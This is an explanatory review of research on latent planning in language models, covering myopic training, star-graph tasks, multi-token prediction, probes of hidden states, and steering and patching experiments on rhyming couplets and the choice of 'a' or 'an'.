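A network may have the capacity to prepare for later tokens without learning to do so. Next-token training scores each forward pass only on the token that comes next, yet researchers can often read later tokens out of a model's hidden states. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) sets out two explanations. Under pre-caching, the model computes something that is useless for predicting the next token but useful for later ones. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that best predict the next token also happen to help with later ones. For example, a hidden state that encodes "this is a bread recipe" helps predict both the next word and the word "oven" three lines later.

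Both explanations would leave the same evidence in a trained model's hidden states, so examining those states doesn't distinguish them. Training experiments can, because the experimenter can remove the training pressure to prepare for later tokens and measure how much worse the model gets.

### Where the pressure to prepare comes from

A transformer uses the same parameters $\theta$ at every position. Write $\theta_i$ for the copy at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ for the loss at position $j$, which is low when the model gives the correct next token a high probability. The gradient of the total loss, which determines how training adjusts the parameters, splits into two sums:

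$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_i \;+\; \sum_{i<j} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The first sum adjusts the computation at each position to predict the next token. The second adjusts the computation at position $i$ to lower the loss at later positions, which attend to the hidden states at $i$. Ordinary next-token training therefore contains a signal for preparing for later tokens.

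Myopic training deletes the second sum. Later positions still attend to earlier ones, but their losses no longer change how the network computes the earlier hidden states. Whatever a myopic model gains from the past comes from breadcrumbs. The myopia gap is the loss of the best myopic model minus the loss of the best unrestricted one:

$$\min_{\tilde\theta \in \mathbb{M}} \ell(\tilde\theta) - \min_{\theta} \ell(\theta)$$

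Here $\mathbb{M}$ contains the parameter settings at which no forward pass could do better on its own token, given the hidden states it receives from the past. Wu and colleagues estimate the gap by training one network normally and another myopically. Their proof that myopic training reaches such a setting assumes a convex loss, which real networks don't have.

### A task that demands preparation

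Wu and colleagues first built a task that a small network can hardly solve without pre-caching. The input at position $n$ is a random number $x_n$ and a coin flip $z_n$, which equals 1 with probability $p$. The correct output is

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

If the coin shows 0, the network repeats the current number, $x_n$. If it shows 1, the network has to add up the sines of the previous ten numbers. The output at position $n$ never involves the sine of $x_n$, so computing that sine at position $n$ can only help with later outputs.

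A two-layer network can compute each sine in its first layer, and its second layer can add up ten of them at a later position. Without this preparation, the second layer has to collect ten raw numbers and compute a complicated function of all of them at once. The losses below are prediction errors divided by $p$ to adjust for how rarely the sum matters. A network that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26.

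| $p$ | Chance that a given sine never matters | Normal training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

At $p = 0.3$, myopic training raises the loss more than 300-fold. The first row is more surprising, because the normally trained network still learns to compute the sines even though nine in ten of them never enter any answer. Wu and colleagues confirmed this with linear probes, which are linear functions fitted to recover a quantity from the hidden states. After the first layer, the probes could recover the sine of the current number but none of the earlier sines, and after the second layer they could recover all of them.

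Multiplication, a more familiar task, gave a similar result. A normally trained network with the GPT-2 architecture got 99% of products right when multiplying four-digit numbers by eight-digit ones, while a myopic network got 26%. Padding the inputs with extra zeros helped the normal network, presumably because it used the additional forward passes for intermediate work. But on products of two five-digit numbers, longer padding cut the myopic network's accuracy from 39% to 5%. Extra tokens seem to help only if training has shaped the computation at those positions to help predict later tokens.

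### How much preparation ordinary text requires

For natural language, Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A third network, which received only the current token, had a loss of 5.33.

These losses are average negative logarithms of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. A gap of 0.12 means this probability is typically about 11% lower. Removing all earlier context raises the loss by 2.05, which means the probability is typically 87% lower. So the myopic network kept about 94% of the benefit of context, even though training never adjusted its hidden states to reduce the loss on later tokens. It did slightly better than the normal network at the start of a sequence, where it could devote all its computation to the next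 token, but fell behind as the text grew.

The gap could be small even if the normal model uses a lot of its capacity to prepare for later tokens, because the benefit to later predictions might only slightly exceed the harm to current ones. To check, Wu and colleagues froze the normal model and trained a second network that used the frozen model's hidden states for earlier tokens. This "local myopic" network benefited from the normal model's preparation, but its training did not reward preparing for later tokens. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the normal model's, so preparing for later tokens makes the normal model only slightly worse at predicting the current one.

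Adding an explicit planner to a model of this size also brings only a small gain. In *Learning to Plan Long-Term for Language Modeling*, Mai, Cornille and Moens (2024) gave GPT-2 a module that predicts what kinds of sentences will follow. Perplexity (the exponential of the loss) fell from 25.54 with a single plan one sentence ahead to 25.32 with ten sampled plans ten sentences ahead.

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on open models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upward, the myopia gap grew with model size. Hanna and Ameisen also report that latent planning increases with model size in the Qwen-3 family. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) builds on the Pythia result with a design that sends the gradient from later losses to the model's input stream, away from the parameters that predict the next token.

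The Pythia experiment again used sequences of only 64 tokens, so it could not detect preparation for a later paragraph. All of its runs, both normal and myopic, also started from ordinarily trained checkpoints, because the dataset was too small to train the larger models from scratch. Some pre-cached features may have survived the myopic training, which would make the measured gap too small. Larger models may also have had more of these features to lose, so the gap's growth with model size could partly reflect how much myopic training disrupts an existing model.

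### A stricter form of myopic training

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) found a much larger gap in much smaller networks. On TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, the loss was 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training. With a gap of 0.76, the typical probability of the correct token is less than half as high under myopic training.

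The two papers define myopia differently, and their data and networks also differ. Attention reads past hidden states through keys and values, and Wu and colleagues let later losses update the parameters that compute them. Their myopic network could therefore learn to use breadcrumbs, which are features computed to predict the current token that also help with later ones. Rofin and colleagues block those updates too, which probably explains part of the larger gap they find. Myopia gaps from different papers therefore don't all measure the same thing.

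The myopic TinyStories networks still learned grammar. Probes for parts of speech and syntactic relations worked about equally well on the myopic and normal networks. Probes for a token's position within the whole story worked better on the normal networks, because pre-caching helped those networks represent it.

Rofin and colleagues identify a third way for a network to acquire features that don't help with the next token. Because all positions share parameters, a computation learned for one position also runs at the others. They call this circuit sharing and estimated its effect in a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. The hidden states still represented squares that had no bearing on the next legal moves, though less accurately than other squares. Circuit sharing and pre-caching both contributed to this, and circuit sharing seems to have contributed more.

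They then turned to Google's Gemma 2 2B, which was too expensive to retrain. They removed many features from its hidden states, one at a time, and compared how each removal affected the next prediction and later ones. Separately, they fitted a linear function to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from the hidden states. The features this function relied on tended to be the ones that mattered most for the next token. This favours the breadcrumbs explanation, and it means that reading a later word out of a hidden state is weak evidence that the model prepared it.

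### The star graph and the missing training signal

The signal from later losses was enough for the network to learn to prepare in the sine task, but it isn't enough in the star-graph task that Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. A star graph has several separate paths of equal length leading out from one start node. The prompt lists the edges in random order and names the start node and a goal node at the end of one path. The model has to write the path between them, beginning at the start node.

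In a graph with the edges 8→5, 4→7, 2→8, 1→9, 4→2 and 7→1, the path from the start, 4, to the goal, 5, is 4, 2, 8, 5. The only choice is at 4, which leads to both 2 and 7. Working backward makes this choice easy, because 8 leads to 5, 2 leads to 8, and 4 leads to 2. But the model has to write 2 before it writes 8 and 5, the nodes that show why 2 is correct.

Next-token training uses teacher forcing, which means that the model receives the correct earlier tokens when it predicts each token of an answer, even if it would have written different ones. Suppose the answer is a path through a graph that includes 2, 8 and 5 in that order. To predict 8, the model receives 2 and only has to find the edge that starts there. It then predicts 5 the same way from 8. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's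 cues.

Once the network has learned the lookup, the losses on 8 and 5 are close to zero, and so are their gradients. The second sum in the gradient therefore no longer trains the network to work out the path in advance. Only the loss on 2 remains. To predict that token correctly, the network has to chain several lookups backward. With $c$ candidate operations for each of $l$ steps, there are $c^l$ combinations, and one wrong step makes a combination no better than a guess. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under assumptions that formalise this picture, that learning from the first token alone takes time exponential in $l$.

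They trained small transformers from scratch, as well as a pretrained GPT-2 large and Mamba, a recurrent architecture. Each run used 200,000 graphs of one shape and continued until the model fitted its training data. On new graphs of the same shape with $d$ paths, accuracy stayed at about $1/d$, the rate of random guessing. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it was the correct one, as the shortcut explanation predicts.

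Here the model has not learned how to plan, so its first decision is already a guess, and checking the output for errors afterwards would not teach it to plan. This is a different problem from small errors compounding over a long text. A model with a 1% error rate per token has an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens, but it could still have learned how to plan.

### What training on several future tokens changes

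Bachmann and Nagarajan tried two remedies. The first reversed the answer, so that the model writes the path from goal to start, and this made the task learnable even for models trained from scratch. The second kept the original order but replaced the correct earlier tokens with dummy symbols, which forces the model to work out the whole path from the prompt. Most networks trained this way could not even fit the training data. But the method worked on some of the easier graphs, where GPT-2 large learned the later nodes before the earlier ones, which suggests that it was working backward.

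Multi-token prediction is a milder change. The network keeps its usual input but has $k$ output heads, which predict the next $k$ tokens from the same position:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{kT}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_m(x_{t+m} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict several upcoming tokens at once, then used only the first head to generate text one token at a time. On star graphs with two paths of five nodes, networks trained on next-token prediction stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they used. Networks trained to predict one extra token ($k = 2$) reached 100% with 500,000 examples.

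They prove why in a simplified two-layer network, for paths of three nodes: the start, a middle node $v$ and the goal. The prompt ends with the goal followed by the start, and the next token should be $v$. The second head reads only the first layer and has to predict the token after $v$, which is the goal. Since the goal is always one position before the end of the prompt, this trains the first layer to attend one position back. That also helps in the edge list, where $v$ comes right before the goal. The second layer then only has to find the goal in the edge list and copy the $v$ that the first layer fetched there.

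Next-token training alone pushes the first layer the other way, because an untrained second layer averages over all positions and $v$ never appears one position before the end of the prompt. The gradient therefore moves attention away from the position where it is needed. Weights that solve the task exist in both cases, but next-token training doesn't reach them. A standard eight-layer network with several heads, trained on larger star graphs, showed the same backward attention pattern.

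Multi-token training does more than remove the Clever Hans cheat. Huang and colleagues also tested it on binary trees, which branch at every step, so looking up the previous node is never enough to determine the next one. Next-token training improved with more data and larger networks, but multi-token training was better in most settings. The advantage varied widely on two other puzzles. In Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 60% with next-token training to 65% with seven heads. In 3-SAT, where it looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, two heads raised accuracy from 10% to 28% and seven raised it to 87%.

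Multi-token training doesn't always solve the star graph task. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that it failed with four heads on graphs with five paths of length five, while training a network to predict the order of upcoming tokens reached perfect accuracy. The amount of data also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) attributes its lower scores for some rival methods to its use of a fixed set of 200,000 graphs, since the earlier tests of those methods generated new graphs for every batch.

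Star graphs also favour methods that work backward, because the route from the goal never branches. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) introduces a two-sided version that branches near both ends. Many real planning problems are probably closer to this version, which the proof by Huang and colleagues doesn't cover.

### Whether the star graph is about planning at all

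Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, reproduces the failure on graphs with as few as nine nodes but disputes what it means. Small changes to the data make the task learnable even with teacher forcing. Masking some of the supplied path tokens works, as does training on paths of different lengths or on trees. It also works to name a random node along the path as the goal during training, and the end node only in the test.

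The last change is informative because it still lets the model use the Clever Hans cheat. Frydenlund concludes that the original task lacks easier subproblems. A model that has learned to find a goal two steps away can build on that to find one three steps away, but the original training data contains only paths of one length.

He also trained models to write out which first node belongs with which end node before giving the answer. This requires following edges but not choosing between paths, and the models solved the task in only 4 of 80 runs. He takes this as a sign that the difficulty lies in reconstructing a path and has little to do with planning. I find the distinction less clear than he does, since planning in this task amounts to reconstructing the path in advance. The result does show that failure on star graphs is weak evidence about a model's ability to weigh options.

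Writing the plan down removes the difficulty, provided the training data shows how. Frydenlund's models easily learned to write the reversed path first and then the answer, but they did not discover the reversed order when he let them list the path's nodes in any order. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) similarly inserts information about later tokens into the training sequences, leaving teacher forcing unchanged, and reports that planning improves with model capacity. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) avoids reinforcement learning in its star-graph experiments because reinforcement learning usually lets a model write out its reasoning, which makes latent planning hard to isolate.

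Frydenlund showed that next-token training can succeed on small graphs, but not that it does so efficiently, since none of his methods scaled well to more or longer paths. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjectured that the same failure would affect story writing, where an author has to settle the backstory before writing the conflict that depends on it, but they did not test this. On Frydenlund's account, natural text should be easier to learn from because it contains dependencies of many lengths.

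Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) narrow the original claim further in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. They trained networks to memorise the edges of one huge star graph, so the prompt needed to contain only the goal. They trained on the first step of 75% of the paths and tested on the others. Accuracy was as high as 100%, on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, although the networks received no training signal from the later steps.

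The explanation seems to be that the network, while memorising individual edges, gives nodes on the same path similar vectors. Finding the first step then takes a single comparison with the goal's vector, instead of a chain of lookups. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues put a new graph in the prompt, next-token training failed as before. A model may therefore be able to plan over material it learned in training but fail on an equally simple structure that first appears in its context window. So far, the evidence for this comes only from symbolic tasks.

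### Measuring how far ahead the hidden states reach

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measure planning distance by asking how much the hidden states before the output have in common with the states that choose later tokens. Their measure is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

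The mutual information between $A$ and $B$ is zero when they are independent. Estimating it for thousands of raw numbers is impractical, so the researchers train a second network to compress each set of hidden states into one of a limited number of codes, then count how often each pair of codes occurs together. Here $A$ is the code for the prompt's hidden states in every layer but the last, and $B$ is the code for the last-layer state used to select a token some distance into the output. If the mutual information stays high as that distance grows, the prompt's hidden states carry information about later token choices.

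They applied this to networks with the architecture of GPT-3 Small. On sentences from an artificial grammar, the mutual information was highest for the first generated token and fell to about a fifth of that ten tokens later. But when the model had to find a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal through two or four intermediate nodes, the information about later nodes stayed high. With two intermediate nodes, the prompt's states carried more information about the second than about the first, which fits with working backward from the goal.

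Some of this contrast comes from differences between the tasks. The edge list in the prompt largely determines the later nodes of a path, whereas a grammar allows many continuations, and even a model that plans can't predict which one it will sample. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning, and they compare values only within a single experiment. Mutual information also doesn't establish causation, since the hidden states may contain information about a later node that the model doesn't use.

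Multi-token training changed the planning distance only slightly, with no consistent difference from next-token training, but it raised accuracy on the longer paths from 60% to 85%. Next-token training did not collapse here as it does on star graphs, but this task is easier because each graph contains two correct paths.

For problems the model solved, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also measured how much information the prompt's states carried about the correct path that the model did not write, and divided it by the information they carried about a decoy path that shared no nodes with either correct path. A ratio above 1 means the states carried more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy.

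| Training | Ratio, short paths | Accuracy | Ratio, long paths | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Multi-token | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, so the networks encode more than the path they are about to write. The preference is strong for short paths and much weaker for long ones. It could come from comparing alternatives, but a simpler process would also produce it. A network that works backward from the goal would encode parts of every path that leads there, including the one it doesn't use.

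## Evidence of plans inside trained models

In the training experiments, researchers could build a network to suit the question, but with a finished language model they have to work with its hidden states. They can try to use those states to predict what the model will write, which can show that the states contain information about later text. To show that the model uses this information, they have to change the states and check whether it writes something else.

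### Reading ahead from hidden states

Probes, which recovered sines and parts of speech in the training experiments, can also look for later tokens. A linear probe for this purpose turns a hidden state $h$ into a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Researchers fit the probe's parameters, $W$ and $b$, on some texts and test the probe on others. If it predicts the later token better than a guess made without the hidden state, the state contains some information about that token.

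*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether a model's hidden state contains information about tokens beyond the next one. The researchers used GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters. For example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The hidden state at "in" has to produce "New", but it might already contain "York" as well. Their best method copied the hidden state into the model while it processed an unrelated prompt, which they had optimised to bring the information out. This recovered the token after next about 48% of the time, compared with 20% for a bigram model, which predicts each token from the previous one alone.

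The figure overstates how well GPT-J predicts later tokens. Pal and colleagues tested only places where the model had predicted the next token correctly, and they supplied "New" before asking for "York". Accuracy was 95% where GPT-J gave its next token a probability near 1, and 26% where that probability was lowest. Much of the success therefore probably came from highly predictable text.

On ordinary text, the signal of upcoming tokens fades within a few words. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, fitted linear probes to three large open models as they continued passages from a general text collection. A probe counted as correct if the true token was among its top five predictions. Even by this lenient measure, accuracy fell steadily with distance, and eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than predicting the most common tokens.

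In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict upcoming tokens in the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. They had first trained the smaller model on their twelve tasks to make its reasoning short and regular. For each of the next two tokens in the smaller model's reasoning, the correct token was among the probes' top five predictions more than half the time. Accuracy fell for later tokens, and was much lower for Qwen3-32B. The probes could predict further ahead only where the reasoning followed a fixed pattern, such as counting through a list.

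On problems that need several steps, probes could detect the answer only at the end. In the parity task, the model counts how often a digit occurs in a sequence. With one digit left to count, the probes gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51, which is about chance. Right after the last digit, they gave it 0.97 in the smaller model and 0.94 in Qwen3-32B. However, parity is an especially hard case for latent planning.

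On multiple-choice questions about common sense and general knowledge, the probes could partly predict the answer from the first few reasoning tokens, but they were less accurate than the same model answering with its reasoning switched off. Xu and colleagues describe this early signal as a gist, not the product of a worked-out plan. The probes were mostly poor at predicting the total length of the reasoning. They did well on parity, but the reasoning on that task grows with the length of the input, which is already in the prompt.

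Even a rough plan can be used to save tokens. Xu and colleagues probed the first five reasoning tokens of Qwen3-32B and switched the reasoning off if the probe predicted an answer with high confidence. The model then skipped its reasoning on 16% of the common-sense questions, 12% of the general-knowledge questions and none of the parity problems. Average accuracy across all the tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

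Broader properties of a response can be predicted from a model's hidden states before the response begins. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks, called probes, on the prompt's hidden states in several models with seven or eight billion parameters. The probes predicted, better than chance, how long the response would be, how many steps a maths solution would take and which of four animals would appear in a story. They also predicted which answer a model would give after explaining itself, and whether an answer would be right. Most of these results held, with lower accuracy, on datasets the probes had not been trained on. Within a model family, the probes worked better on larger models.

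The probes' accuracy in predicting the animal and whether an answer would be correct started high, fell in the middle of the response and rose again towards the end. Dong and colleagues interpret this as the model first making an overall plan, then writing more locally, token by token, for a stretch. But they had fitted the probes in advance and reused them at each point, so accuracy may have fallen only because the model represented the same information differently in the middle.

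### What a successful probe leaves open

Hanna and Ameisen argue that being able to predict a model's later outputs from its hidden states doesn't show that the model planned them. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, for example, a probe could probably predict many of the later numbers from its hidden states, but the model needs no plan because it only has to add two each time. They also say that probes can recover information that a model never uses.

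Many of the properties that Dong and colleagues predicted from hidden states may be predictable from the prompt alone. A request for fifty ideas makes a long response likely, and a hard medical question makes a wrong answer likely. The hidden states have to represent the prompt anyway, so the probe could be inferring these properties from information about the prompt, even if the model has no plan for its response.

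Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, had two small models write lists of random heights. They used the models' hidden states to predict later numbers in the lists, and found that predictions were worse for numbers further ahead but improved as each model wrote more text. They interpret this as a plan that settles over time, but a list that falls into a repeating pattern would give the same result.

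Failed probes are also inconclusive. A more flexible probe might have found a plan that Xu and colleagues missed, and when a model samples its tokens at random, even a complete plan would not determine the exact words. Researchers have to intervene on a representation to find out whether a model relies on it.

### Changing the planned word in a poem

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, writes rhyming couplets. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised most of that line and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or it could have chosen "rabbit" first and written towards it.

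To tell these apart, the researchers needed a readable version of the hidden computation. Besides attention, each transformer layer contains an MLP, a block that transforms the vector at each position separately. A transcoder is a second network that learns to imitate an MLP. In its simplest form, it takes the MLP's input $h$ and computes

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \tilde h' = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

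where $f$ is a simple nonlinear function and $\tilde h'$ approximates the MLP's output. The vector $z$ is much longer than $h$, but training keeps nearly all of its entries at zero for any given input. Each entry is a feature, and ideally it is active for only one concept. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely. They can then draw a feature circuit, a graph of how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the others and the final output.

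At the line break, before Haiku began the second line, the sound of "grab it" activated features for that rhyme, which in turn activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model tended to end the line on "habit", and the words before it changed as well. "Like a starving rabbit" became "a powerful habit". In the circuit for the word "like", the "rabbit" features had activated features that promote comparisons, which explains why "like" disappeared when they were suppressed.

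The researchers also inserted their own plans by adding features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended the next line with the inserted word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot couplet, inserting "green" at any token other than the line break had no effect.

The 70% figure measures how well Haiku can write towards a word that somebody else has chosen. It is less clear how often Haiku chooses a word in advance itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder, which only approximates the model, missed some of these features. The researchers say their circuits gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present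 the poems as proof that the mechanism exists and do not estimate how common it is.

### A two-part test, applied to "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen based their definition of latent planning on the Haiku result. It requires the model's representation of a later word both to cause the model to write that word, which they call forward planning, and to shape the text before it, which they call backward planning. After "The capital of Texas", for example, a model may already represent "Austin", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" next either way, so the representation doesn't shape the words in between.

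One study tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the likely next noun, "accountant", calls for "an". The dataset has 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 call for "a" and 105 for "an". Because "a" is also much more common in English, a model could default to it without planning the noun and still usually be right.

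All five models wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Only the 14-billion-parameter model did as well on "an". The two smallest models always chose "a", and the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters fell in between.

The feature circuits suggest how the larger models choose the correct article. At the word "is", features for accounting are active and feed into features that promote "an". Where a model had chosen correctly, Hanna and Ameisen set these planning features to zero, which reduced the probability of the correct article in "an" cases. Where it had chosen wrongly, they multiplied the features by five, and the probability of "an" rose sharply. Neither change had much effect on "a" cases, where the model can default to "a". Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

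The boost also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which seem to have much the same mechanism but use it less reliably. Far fewer planning features were active when these models wrongly wrote "a" than when they correctly wrote "an". In the largest model, many were active in both cases.

The "accountant" feature raises the probability of "an" mostly through other features, such as the ones that promote "an". A simpler explanation would be that it does so directly, but when the researchers boosted the planning features while holding all the other features fixed, most of the benefit disappeared.

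Hanna and Ameisen found similar planning features in a second task, in which some dogs leave and the model has to write either "there is 1 dog" or "there are" with a larger number. They used this task because the model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit, which is less likely for a verb and a number. Smaller models could work out the number but still produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

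A Spanish version of the article task was less successful. For "el pulpo" (the octopus), the planning features represented the English word, which has no grammatical gender. A model can therefore represent the right idea in advance without representing the property it needs to choose the next word.

### Rhymes in Qwen-3

The article comes immediately before the noun, so these tasks test planning only one word ahead. Rhyming couplets require planning further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen used Qwen-3 32B to write 985 opening lines on 43 topics, so that the models could not have memorised them, and had each model complete the couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if pairs that share only a vowel sound, like "craze" and "page", are included.

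In the larger models, the circuit looks more like improvisation than like Haiku's plan. The model writes most of the second line with little sign of a target. As the line nears its end, features that signal this make the model attend back to the end of the first line, and the rhyme sound it retrieves there influences the last word.

To test forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen used steering, which means changing a model's hidden states during generation to push the output in a chosen direction. They suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those from another couplet. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so the rhyme features do influence the ending.

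Backward planning was harder to find. Steering changed words in the middle of the second line as well as the last one, but the earlier changes might not have prepared for the new rhyme. To test this, the researchers removed the last word from both the steered line and the original, then asked the model to finish each one while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the earlier changes had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often from the steered line, but it did about equally well with both. With steering switched off, the model finished the steered line with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

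This test could miss some preparation, because the steering stays on while the model picks the last word, and strong steering could produce the new rhyme after almost any context. Hanna and Ameisen did find a few features in the larger models that promote a particular rhyme word shortly before it appears. When they boosted these features while the models continued children's stories, the models sometimes wrote phrases that led up to the word, such as "in the night" or "had a recurring dream". Larger models did this more often, but it also depended on the strength of the boost, and such features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

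Hanna and Ameisen suspect that models learn backward planning late because they have to learn how to prepare for a word separately in each kind of context, and simpler improvements may lower the training loss first. Teacher forcing may also weaken the pressure to learn it, because it corrects a wrong "a" before the model continues. Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own mistakes, so they suggest that it may create more pressure to plan.

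### Planning in models with one billion parameters

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) report planning in much smaller models. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, and found signs of both forward and backward planning in all of them. Their definition of planning also has two parts, but its forward part requires only that a representation encode some property of the later word, such as its rhyme sound.

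Their method needs no transcoder. They took opening lines from two rhyme families, such as lines that rhyme with "sick" and lines that rhyme with "pain", and averaged the hidden states at one position near the end of the line. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages, scaled up slightly:

$$s = 1.5\,(\bar h_{\text{pain}} - \bar h_{\text{sick}})$$

Researchers added a steering vector for a target rhyme at a single token and let the model write the second line. Most models then produced the target rhyme about as often as they rhymed without steering.

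To measure backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line of each finished couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in that word again. Without the first line, the model could infer the rhyme only from the rest of the second line. Every model recovered the right rhyme family more often than chance. Lines written while the model was steered toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one.

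The method also affected the choice between "a" and "an". The researchers wrote questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart" and steered at the question mark. Steering towards a different noun changed both the noun in the answer and how often the model wrote "an" before it, again in all 23 models.

The two papers' findings conflict less than their headlines suggest. For "a" and "an", Hanna and Ameisen test whether a model reliably picks the rarer article, while Maar and colleagues test whether steering changes how often it appears. Steering a weak mechanism can change how often the rarer article appears even if the model doesn't pick it reliably. Maar and colleagues also find weaker planning in smaller models.

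The rhyme tests differ in a similar way. A test that has the model fill in the last word without seeing the first line can detect slight preparation, because any improvement over chance counts. Hanna and Ameisen look for an advantage over the original line while the steering still pushes towards the new rhyme, and such an advantage is harder to detect. They also steer only the rhyme features identified by a rough rule, which they say misses many. Maar and colleagues use the whole average difference and choose the layer and position where it works best. The choice of models can't be the main explanation, since both papers include Qwen3.

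In the more sensitive test, a shared topic can look like a planned rhyme. An opening line that ends in "night" is often about the evening, and a second line about the evening may suggest "light" whether or not the model planned a rhyme. Comparing the result with how often other rhyme families appear doesn't fully rule this out.

The preparation that Maar and colleagues found may also cover only a few words. After a line ending in "brick", Gemma 2 9B wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When the researchers steered it towards the rhyme with "pain", it favoured "sun and rain" after "enduring". They traced much of the effect to two attention heads, the parts of a layer that each compute their own attention weights. Both heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually affect the output only near the end of the second line. That would fit the short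 phrases Hanna and Ameisen saw in larger Qwen models.

### Where in the text the plan sits

Results from the end of the first line can also be hard to interpret, because the rhyme word is there. Changing the hidden states at that word would change the ending of the second line even in a model that improvises the line and looks back for a rhyme only at the last moment. The line break is a better place to test because it comes after the rhyme word and has no sound of its own. Lindsey et al. found Haiku's plan at the line break, but when Maar and colleagues tested other models, steering there worked well in only two model sizes, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

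Ma and Rui used activation patching to compare the two positions in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They ran a model on two opening lines with different rhymes, copied the hidden states at one token from one run into the other, and checked which rhyme the model produced. The table gives the share of completions that switched to the copied rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the states in every layer.

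| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models, only Gemma 3 27B clearly relied on the line break. Patching one layer at a time showed that the rhyme word controls the ending in the early layers and that the line break takes over around layer 30 of 62. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads, which could reproduce about 90% of the effect of the best single-layer patch at the line break.

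These results also show that a model's internal states can contain information that the model barely uses. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, probes at the line break predicted the coming rhyme word far better than they predicted a token eight places ahead in ordinary text, but patching those same states barely changed the rhyme. The probe results alone would suggest that all three large models hold a plan at the line break.

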